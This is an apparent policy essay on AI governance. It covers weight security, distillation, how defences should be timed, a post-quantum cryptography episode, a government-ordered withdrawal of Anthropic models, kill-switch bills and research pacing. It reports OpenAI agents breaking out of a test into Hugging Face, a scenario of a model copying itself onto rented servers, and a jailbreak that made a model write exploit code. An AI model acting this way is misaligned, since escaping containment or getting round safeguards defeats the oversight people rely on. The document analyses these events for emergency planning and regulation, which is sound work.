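A rival that steals a model's weights does not need to train the model, so chip controls do little to stop the rival from using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

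| Level | Attackers that it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Companies have a commercial interest in protecting their models, but Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why they will do too little. First, they bear only part of the harm from a security failure. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in an AI system to use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, they compete fiercely, so a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Nevo concludes from leading developers' published commitments that they do not plan to secure their systems robustly.

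Level 5 will almost certainly take years to reach, because a company would need specially designed hardware and buildings and probably help from intelligence agencies. A government therefore cannot count on it during a six-month buffer, but can press companies for quicker improvements, such as letting fewer employees copy the weights and limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold them. These measures would stop many criminals and slow down a state. The worst outcome for the buffer would be a thief publishing the weights. A state might well keep a stolen model secret, which would leave terrorists no closer to having it.

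Security of this kind does not prevent *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, because the developer can get those answers by paying for access like any other customer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was "an illegal distillation" of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, distillation would help explain how Chinese companies keep up with so much less computing power.

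An AI company can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, looking for accounts that ask huge numbers of systematic questions, and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest users, and a determined rival can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Holding a model back from general release works better because outsiders cannot get its answers to train on, but it costs the developer much more in lost sales.

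American limits on open release would not lengthen the buffer between the frontier and the best open model as long as that model is foreign. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. An American rule would bind Amazon, whose open model is six months behind the frontier, but not the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that is three months behind. The rule would help only if an American company were about to release the best open model.

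### Matching a defence to the buffer

Suppose the buffer is six months. If a defence takes three months and work begins as soon as the dangerous ability appears, the defence is ready three months early. If it takes 18 months, attackers have the ability for 12 months before the defence is ready.

More generally, suppose the buffer lasts *b* months, the defence takes *d* months, and work on it starts *s* months after the ability first appears. The period of exposure is then *s* + *d* − *b* months, or zero if that number is negative. If forecasters give advance notice, work can start before the ability appears, making *s* negative.

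| Situation | Exposure with a 3-month defence | Exposure with an 18-month defence |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts at once, 6-month buffer | None | 12 months |
| Work starts 4 months late, 6-month buffer | 1 month | 16 months |
| Work starts at once, 9-month buffer | None | 9 months |
| Work starts 12 months early, 6-month buffer | None | None |

For the quick defence, a longer buffer helps only if the work starts late, so the government should concentrate on starting promptly. For the slow defence, three more months of buffer help, but half the defence is still unbuilt when the ability spreads. Finishing it before then requires either an early start or a buffer as long as Gladstone's target.

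If widespread access to the ability adds one percentage point of risk a year, lengthening the buffer by three months removes a quarter of a percentage point. Finishing the defence three months sooner removes the same amount, so the government should choose whichever is cheaper.

Most defences take effect in stages. If the 18-month project gives half its protection after nine months, the country is fully exposed for three months and half exposed for nine. That is equivalent to 7.5 months of full exposure, compared with 12 if nothing worked until the end. When a defence is slow, planners should therefore do the most useful parts first, even if the whole project then finishes later.

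### Early access for people who defend software

Finding and fixing flaws in software is among the quicker defences. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to selected companies under a programme called Glasswing. These companies could use it to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. *The Defender's Window*, a report from the security company LRQA, puts the number of companies at roughly 50. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, by contrast, was open to thousands of verified defenders.

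Giving only a short list of companies access to a model lowers the risk that someone leaks or misuses it, and this works well if those companies make widely used software. But hospitals, water companies and volunteers who maintain free software also have to fix their systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months.

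Vetted defenders also need access to model versions with looser restrictions, much as AISI did for its tests. Safeguards that don't distinguish investigators from intruders can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, safeguards kept American models from helping to investigate, and according to Axios, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 instead.

Publishing a security fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users are protected. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish changes to the code before users receive the finished update. GLM-5.3 used those published fixes to identify the flaws and write attacks that took effect after a single click. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Attackers may therefore need only the time between a fix's publication and its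 installation to exploit a flaw. Developers can respond by publishing the fix and the update together, and users can respond by installing updates automatically. Machines that nobody can update, such as some older hospital equipment, have to be disconnected or replaced, which may take years.

LRQA expected defenders to keep their advantage for 12 to 18 months from early 2026, or until early to mid-2027. The measured lags suggest a shorter period, though AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An organisation that plans around LRQA's estimate will leave its most important repairs too late if the advantage ends sooner, whereas one that plans for six months loses little by finishing early.

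### Screening DNA orders and preparing for epidemics

To keep the genetic material of dangerous viruses from attackers, companies that sell custom DNA can screen their orders in five steps:

1. The customer sends the company the sequence of DNA to make.
2. Software compares the sequence, and the proteins it encodes, with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If there is a match, a specialist decides whether it matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so most matches mean nothing.
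4. For a worrying match, the company checks who the customer is, where they work and why they need the material.
5. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company refuses the order and alerts the authorities. It keeps a record, so that investigators can later connect orders that an attacker split between several companies.

The steps fail if an attacker finds a company that does not follow them, prints DNA with a benchtop machine, or designs a sequence unlike anything in the database. Universal coverage therefore matters more than perfect software at any one company.

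The US government has relied on research funding to encourage screening of synthetic DNA orders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise the framework. Grant conditions do not bind private buyers in any case, and requiring all sellers of synthetic DNA to screen would need an act of Congress. A company can add a newly dangerous sequence to its database within days, but closing the gap left by companies that do not screen could take longer than the buffer.

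The buffer for some biological knowledge has probably ended. Toner judged that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens began when OpenAI said its models were close to being able to do so, and OpenAI's o3 outscored virologists on a written test by April 2025. Open models have since surpassed the general capability of models from that period. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models tested for comparison. The remaining protection comes largely from the difficulty of laboratory work and from any screening that companies already do. Most beginners in the 2025 trial failed at the laboratory work, and current screening falls short of the mandatory screening that experts assumed in their lower forecast.

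Medical defences vary widely in how soon they can be ready. A government with money can stockpile protective masks within months. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was extraordinarily fast. Toner also suggests a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, but research on these could take years and might fail. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine and networks that detect outbreaks early are a safer investment for a three-year strategy, because they shorten the response to whatever pathogen appears and don't require predicting which one AI will make easier to build.

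### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

The strategy faced an unusually clear test in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the American government.

The two companies tried to lengthen the buffer by withholding their methods, restricting access to the findings and tightening security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone else develop such attacks. They want everyone to switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the official American standards for them.

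In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA (America's codebreaking and communications security agency) and two other federal offices said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster upgrade. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies signed, supported the call.

The dates below, apart from the AI companies' own, come from Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

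| Who | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases use post-quantum methods | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems finish switching, critical ones first | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems finish switching | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | The mandatory switch is complete | 2030, previously 2035 |

The AI companies have given themselves about seven months, which is close to the current lag between closed and open models, but the federal deadline is much later. If somebody else finds the same weaknesses by the end of 2027, an agency that finishes at the end of 2030 will have been exposed for three years. This is only a possibility, since exploiting the weaknesses may take more skill or computing power than most attackers have, but two companies found them independently, so a third could too.

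Switching encryption methods also does not protect messages that someone has already copied. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they can store until they are able to read them. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca accounts for this. If information must stay secret for *x* years, the switch takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years, the information is at risk whenever *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for five years, the switch takes seven months and attackers need one year. The hospital finishes five months before attackers can break the old method, but they can still read copied records sent just before the switch for more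 than four and a half of the five years. Organisations should therefore switch first for information that must stay secret longest.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed change will be much more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems out of service. The government did not name the affected algorithms, so engineers had to rely on rumours, some about a standard called P-256, to decide what to replace first. Secrecy kept a possible clue from attackers, but it also made the defence slower and more chaotic. Telling a larger group of engineers in confidence might have been a better compromise. The standards agency NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, which would at least give organisations a common plan.

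Post-quantum cryptography may itself need replacing. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. According to Otto, the company found no practical way to break them but became slightly less confident in their long-term security. Engineers should therefore build systems that let them change the cryptographic method without rebuilding everything else. This takes more work now, but it could let them complete the next switch within a much shorter buffer.

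### Whether a temporary lead is enough

Critics of restriction say that it always fails in the end. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come so close to the frontier that limiting access to Anthropic's model hardly mattered. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

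Toner agrees that a permanent restriction would fail, and would become oppressive as governments tried to monitor ever more people. But a restriction that fails after six months is still useful if defenders needed only three months to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to controls on AI capabilities. Restriction can therefore help even though, as the critics have shown, it cannot be the whole policy.

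Delaying dangerous capabilities helps most where a defence permanently removes a weakness. Once a company has repaired a software flaw and its customers have installed the update, an attacker gains nothing from discovering that flaw later. Similarly, a successful change of cryptography protects messages sent afterwards. Delay helps less in biology, where people remain vulnerable to new viruses and every stockpile needs renewing. There, a six-month delay reduces the risk only modestly unless the government has started well in advance on the defences that take longest to build.

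Defences can fall behind if new dangers arrive too often. Suppose that a new dangerous ability appears every four months and becomes widely available six months later, and that one team of engineers, handling one ability at a time, needs six months to deal with each. The team finishes the first job just in time, the second two months late and the third four months late, and the delay keeps growing by two months with each job. Extending the six-month buffer to eight months would postpone the first failure by only one round. To stop the backlog from growing, the government would need more engineers, faster tools or longer gaps between new abilities. Toner concedes that if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

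Toner also limits the argument to misuse. The buffer is the time an ability takes to spread beyond its first developer, but an AI system that escapes control can do harm while only that developer has it. Chip controls and secure weights give the public no period of safety from that danger, so someone must be able to stop the developer's work.

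## Preparing to halt or slow AI development

To stop a dangerous AI system, someone must notice the danger, someone must have the legal power to order a halt, and engineers must be able to carry it out. A government can also try to slow a whole line of research before an emergency begins. Both measures are harmful if the danger turns out not to exist, so during the first stage of the strategy a government mostly prepares them and hopes not to use them.

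### Who detects, decides and acts

Governments usually plan for disasters by ranking them by likelihood and damage. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for new and rare dangers. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms, which was how Covid-19 escaped containment. The paper proposes that governments instead work out what they must be able to do across many different emergencies, without estimating how likely each one is.

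In one example, an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Planners can ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge and what power it would have to stop the model. In the United States, the answers are discouraging. The developer would probably notice first, but California gives it 15 days to report an incident unless death or serious injury is imminent. CAISI knows a great deal about frontier models but cannot order anyone to act. The cloud company could switch off the servers, but it may not know which of its customers is an AI system.

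Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. They asked whether a capability would apply in each, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treat the numbers as illustrative. Most of the capabilities would not be available in time without preparation. The government could partly rely on existing institutions for biological and cyber attacks, but could rely on them much less for loss of control.

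Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole response would have a 28 percent chance of working. At 99 percent each, the chance would be 89 percent. A planner should therefore look for the weakest capability before improving one that already works.

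The pilot also compared different rules for setting priorities. Under most of them, coordination within the government and with other countries came first. A crisis committee is useful in almost any emergency, but it needs someone who can turn the model off. When the researchers counted only measures that would end the crisis, restricting a model's deployment qualified in 32 percent of scenarios and mobilising institutions in 4 percent.

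Planners also have to agree on what losing control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, collected definitions that would lead officials to act at very different times. The definition in a 2025 Senate bill covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could include one with an ordinary software fault. Gladstone's definition covers only a system that escapes all human efforts to contain it, by which point an emergency plan is useless.

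Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Emergency plans matter most for bounded loss of control, because a quick response can limit the damage. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face was probably only a deviation, but it would make a good scenario for an emergency exercise.

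Chan and colleagues recommend running war games and agreeing procedures with data-centre operators for pausing particular research jobs. Without such procedures, an official might have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off a whole data centre that also runs hospital software. Exercises should also test how a decision to halt would be carried out, by having someone telephone the company, find the engineer who can stop the model and time how long it takes.

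### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department carried out something close to a live test in June 2026. On 2 June the president had issued the executive order that set up voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt.

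Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

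According to other accounts, the reason was apparently that researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The consultancy RANE (2026) relayed reports that the finding made the White House worry about China's access. The worry was reasonable on its face, because a jailbreak that removed Fable 5's safeguards altogether could give anyone the hacking skills that Anthropic had meant to reserve for vetted users of Mythos 5.

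Anthropic denied that this jailbreak did so. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order denied China nothing it didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in this result and ran the tests itself, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat them.

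The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the department had asked CAISI first, it might have accepted the new classifier without requiring a withdrawal.

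The order worked quickly, and no one could promise that a new statute would. But it interrupted a product that, by Anthropic's account, was available to hundreds of millions of people, and it barred the company's foreign engineers from the model that needed fixing. It would also have been little help against a loss of control, because Anthropic's American staff could still run both models.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work beside official testers, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce. The company is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill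 an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if eight other models could do the same thing. A scale like this would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June.

### Licensing in practice

Export law was poorly suited to the job. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a chatbot's foreign users have only potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and the export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. Officials could in principle have put the models on the list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

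Anthropic complied within hours and worked with the government on a fix, even though the legal case was weak. A company that is losing customers every day has good reason to negotiate rather than wait for a judge.

Critics describe the early-access framework as a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only and says officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it.

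According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026, in Lawfare), the framework's secrecy leaves it unclear which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The pressure on a leading company can fairly be called "licensing in practice," although no developer has to apply for anything, and one withdrawal and one limited release (of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) do not make a complete licensing system.

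Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects to the lack of formal tests or agreed thresholds, and to the timing, since customers were already using the models. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The two sides therefore disagree more about the procedure for using this power than about whether it should exist.

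### Emergency orders in two bills

An *emergency order* is an instruction to stop or restrict the training, use or release of a model because of imminent danger. Gladstone's plan included emergency powers, but in the law that Congress would pass for the fourth year onward. If a danger arose sooner, officials would have to rely on existing law, as they did in June.

In July 2026, members of Congress proposed two ways to fill the gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored one, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The other is part of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act terms below come from her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

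| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground for an order | A serious incident has occurred, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown or causing 10 deaths | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| What the order can stop | Use of the model and access to it | Development, release or internal use |
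| Length | No end date | 45 days if provisional, 90 days if final, renewable on a new finding |
| How the company can object | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | Fast hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order; then the courts |
| Highest fine for defying it | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with prosecution if wilful |

The Kill Switch Act lets officials act only after something has gone wrong. That rules out orders based on speculation, but it means a late response if the incident is an escape or an epidemic. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order based on a prediction, so it adds more protections. The Secretary would have to state in writing the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the company meets them. Private auditors licensed under the same act would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk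 to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Neither bill would easily have supported the June withdrawal. The Amazon report described a jailbreak with no deaths, damage or escape, so it probably would not have met the Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available elsewhere, so Anthropic could have presented its comparison with eight other models at the hearing. The act would also be federal officials' only means of restricting a model on these grounds, so they could not fall back on export law.

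The Kill Switch Act may not cover the Hugging Face incident, even though its sponsors introduced it days after the incident came to light (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The bill excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. Officials could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet. But the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the models was unreleased. The homeland security department could revise that definition by rule, though it would be simpler for Congress to name internal models in the text.

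The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would have been enough for Anthropic's new classifier, which took less than three weeks. A model that hides its intentions from its developer could take far longer to understand. The government could then renew a final order every 90 days, but would need new findings each time. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would have to win in court or persuade the department to relent, and the order would stay in force while its petition was pending. If the department did not answer the petition within five days, the petition would be considered denied.

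Officials can be justified in acting even when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a 45-day order costs the company and its customers $3 billion, the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the order would avert it half the time. By the break-even formula used earlier for the testing agency, the order is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.6 percent. More than 99 of every 100 orders issued at exactly that level would turn out to have been unnecessary, even though officials were right to issue them.

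If most justified orders are false alarms, a few companies and their customers bear the losses from a precaution that protects everyone, which is a good argument for compensation. The Kill Switch Act offers them none, and Trahan's summary doesn't mention any. Compensating companies for every order might make officials too reluctant to issue one, and would reward a developer whose carelessness caused the emergency. A reasonable compromise would be to pay only companies that had followed their own safety frameworks and whose models proved safe. Customers need a backup instead, and the Kill Switch Act requires the department to consider moving essential services to an earlier model before it shuts down the current one.

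The fines may be too small to make companies obey a shutdown order. At $20 million a day, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, which is less than a very successful model might earn. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prosecution is probably more persuasive to executives.

An order comes too late once a model's weights are public, as Khawam (2026) also stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An order could still forbid a planned release, but the developer might claim that this violates its right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises legislators to include First Amendment protections anyway.

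### Pacing automated research

Emergency orders deal with one model at a time, but the 1,300 employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing were worried about the speed of the whole field. They wanted an international effort but did not specify what pacing would involve. IFP found three claims behind the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response.

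IFP found the most evidence for the claim about automation. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on one open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. But automation had not clearly sped up AI progress. As of August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration.

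Whether it will do so depends on what economists call the *returns to research effort*, or *r*. Better AI systems do more research, which produces better AI systems. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research labour to bring the next round sooner. If *r* is below 1, the growth in labour can't keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas, and progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this, but the evidence is mixed.

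IFP's version of pacing takes effect only if such a danger appears. If a company crossed one of the thresholds for dangerous research, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work. The company could run existing models for more customers, build applications such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, or study how to make further automation safe. Progress might still be much faster than it is today, but IFP wants to avoid daily jumps the size of Claude Mythos.

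The threshold would need to be ready early. Suppose officials had set a limit of 50 percent on the share of research that AI does with only high-level supervision. If Anthropic's share kept rising by five points a month, the company would reach the limit about five months after August. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days just to write its main rules. A company could also cheat this measure easily by having a person formally approve each step, so officials should look at how fast models are improving as well as at who does the work.

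### Why a six-week delay gains only days

One company, Anthropic, has tried slowing down on its own. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Its smaller experiments continue.

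In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about one-twentieth of its length.

Much of a delay like this disappears because research carries on. When training starts in January, Anthropic will have six more weeks of experiments to draw on, so the model may be better than the one it would have trained in November. Other companies are not waiting either, and a dangerous capability may first appear in one of their models. A rough calculation with invented shares gives a similar result:

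postponement = length of delay × share not made up later × company's share of overall progress

If Anthropic makes up three-quarters of the time lost in a six-week delay and accounts for a quarter of the field's progress, the delay postpones that progress by 42 × ¼ × ¼, or about 2.6 days. If every leading company delayed in the same way, the postponement would be 10.5 days. It would reach the full six weeks only if they all stopped their smaller experiments too.

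If a dangerous capability adds one percentage point of risk a year, postponing it by two and a half days avoids less than a hundredth of a point. That is a small benefit if postponement is the aim. But Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could reduce risk far more than the delay itself, especially if thieves would otherwise have stolen the next model.

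A halt would also achieve more later, as Todd argued. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a six-week halt would delay more than a year's worth of progress at today's speed. The 14-day wait may be the more important experiment, because it acts directly on the loop in which each model helps build the next.

### Objections to slowing down

Slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth. Because of this, IFP would slow development only once a threshold is reached, and would then move resources toward uses that help people sooner. In Anthropic's case, the harm is probably small for the same reason that the benefit is small. A delay that postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days is unlikely to postpone medical ones by six weeks.

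Rivals are a more difficult problem. The best Chinese open model is about three months behind the best public American ones, so a longer American halt could end that lead. IFP proposes extending the lead, partly through chip controls, and developing technology to check whether other countries are keeping to an agreement. Until that technology exists, a short pause is less risky for the United States than a long one. However, the lead is worth less if the United States cannot control the AI it has built.

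Governments might also abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let officials hold back every company except one they favour. The June withdrawal makes this worry more than theoretical. Published thresholds that apply to every developer would help, as would the FRONTIER Act's requirement that the Secretary justify an order at a hearing. But officials who stretched export law to cover a chatbot might also interpret "imminent" too broadly, and a court could take weeks to correct them.

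Companies that agreed among themselves to slow AI development would run into competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They claim that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives' expressing the same opinion does not prove that they agreed on anything, but the suit may make companies more cautious about discussing a joint delay.

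Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share warnings and test results, but it would probably not protect an agreement to stop training, which is much closer to what competition law forbids.

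A company therefore takes the least legal risk when it delays alone, but a delay by one company also achieves the least. A threshold written into law would remove this problem, because each company would be following the law and would not need an agreement with its competitors.

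## Building the agencies, laws and agreements meant to last

A legal threshold for slowing AI research is useful only if officials can measure the research, and it puts a country at a disadvantage if its rivals have no such limit. A capable agency and an international agreement both take years to build, so the work has to start while the temporary measures are still in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the draft SAFE AI Act as the strongest proposal in Congress. Most of the Act's rules would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if it were enacted in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Open models trail closed ones by three to six months, so by then open models as capable as the best of January 2027 could have been available to download for a year.

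### A testing agency without a statute

No statute establishes CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in its present form, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains, so a later secretary could close it or change its work. Its budget is also only about a tenth of its British counterpart's. Both facts make it harder to recruit experts who could earn far more at an AI company.

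The proposed budget of $84 million a year would support 184 staff, or about $457,000 for each, which has to cover computing power and secure premises as well as salaries. Whether 184 people are enough depends on how many models the law covers. If five leading developers each released six important models a year and CAISI spent 30 days testing each model, two or three tests would be under way at any time. If half the staff were testers, each test could have about 37. If the law also covered versions that companies use internally, and the total rose to 300 a year, about 25 tests would run at once, with fewer than four testers on each.

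Congress has considered two proposals to make the agency more secure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the agency into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days after enactment to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", which would keep the agency's initials. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from the same month, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the agency charge fees, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

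An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. Fees would be a steadier source, but the agency would then depend partly on the companies it examines. The Food and Drug Administration gets close to half its budget from such fees.

None of this is moving quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

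### Licence, audit or government test

Anyone designing a regulator has to decide whether developers need permission to release a model, and who gathers the evidence about it. Under a *licensing* system, a developer may not release a model until the government approves it, while an *audit* system lets the developer release it while an outsider checks that the company follows its safety rules. Government employees or private firms could do the testing in either system.

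Licensing protects the public better from a dangerous release, but it also delays safe models. If one model in 50 is dangerous, the regulator delays 49 safe ones to catch it. OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how opinion later shifted towards lighter rules under which developers publish safety frameworks, as the state laws now require.

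One argument for private testers is that good tests are scarce. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to do the work because "the tests don't exist yet". Competing firms might invent better tests than a single agency would. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that supports this approach, adds that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he calls for a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

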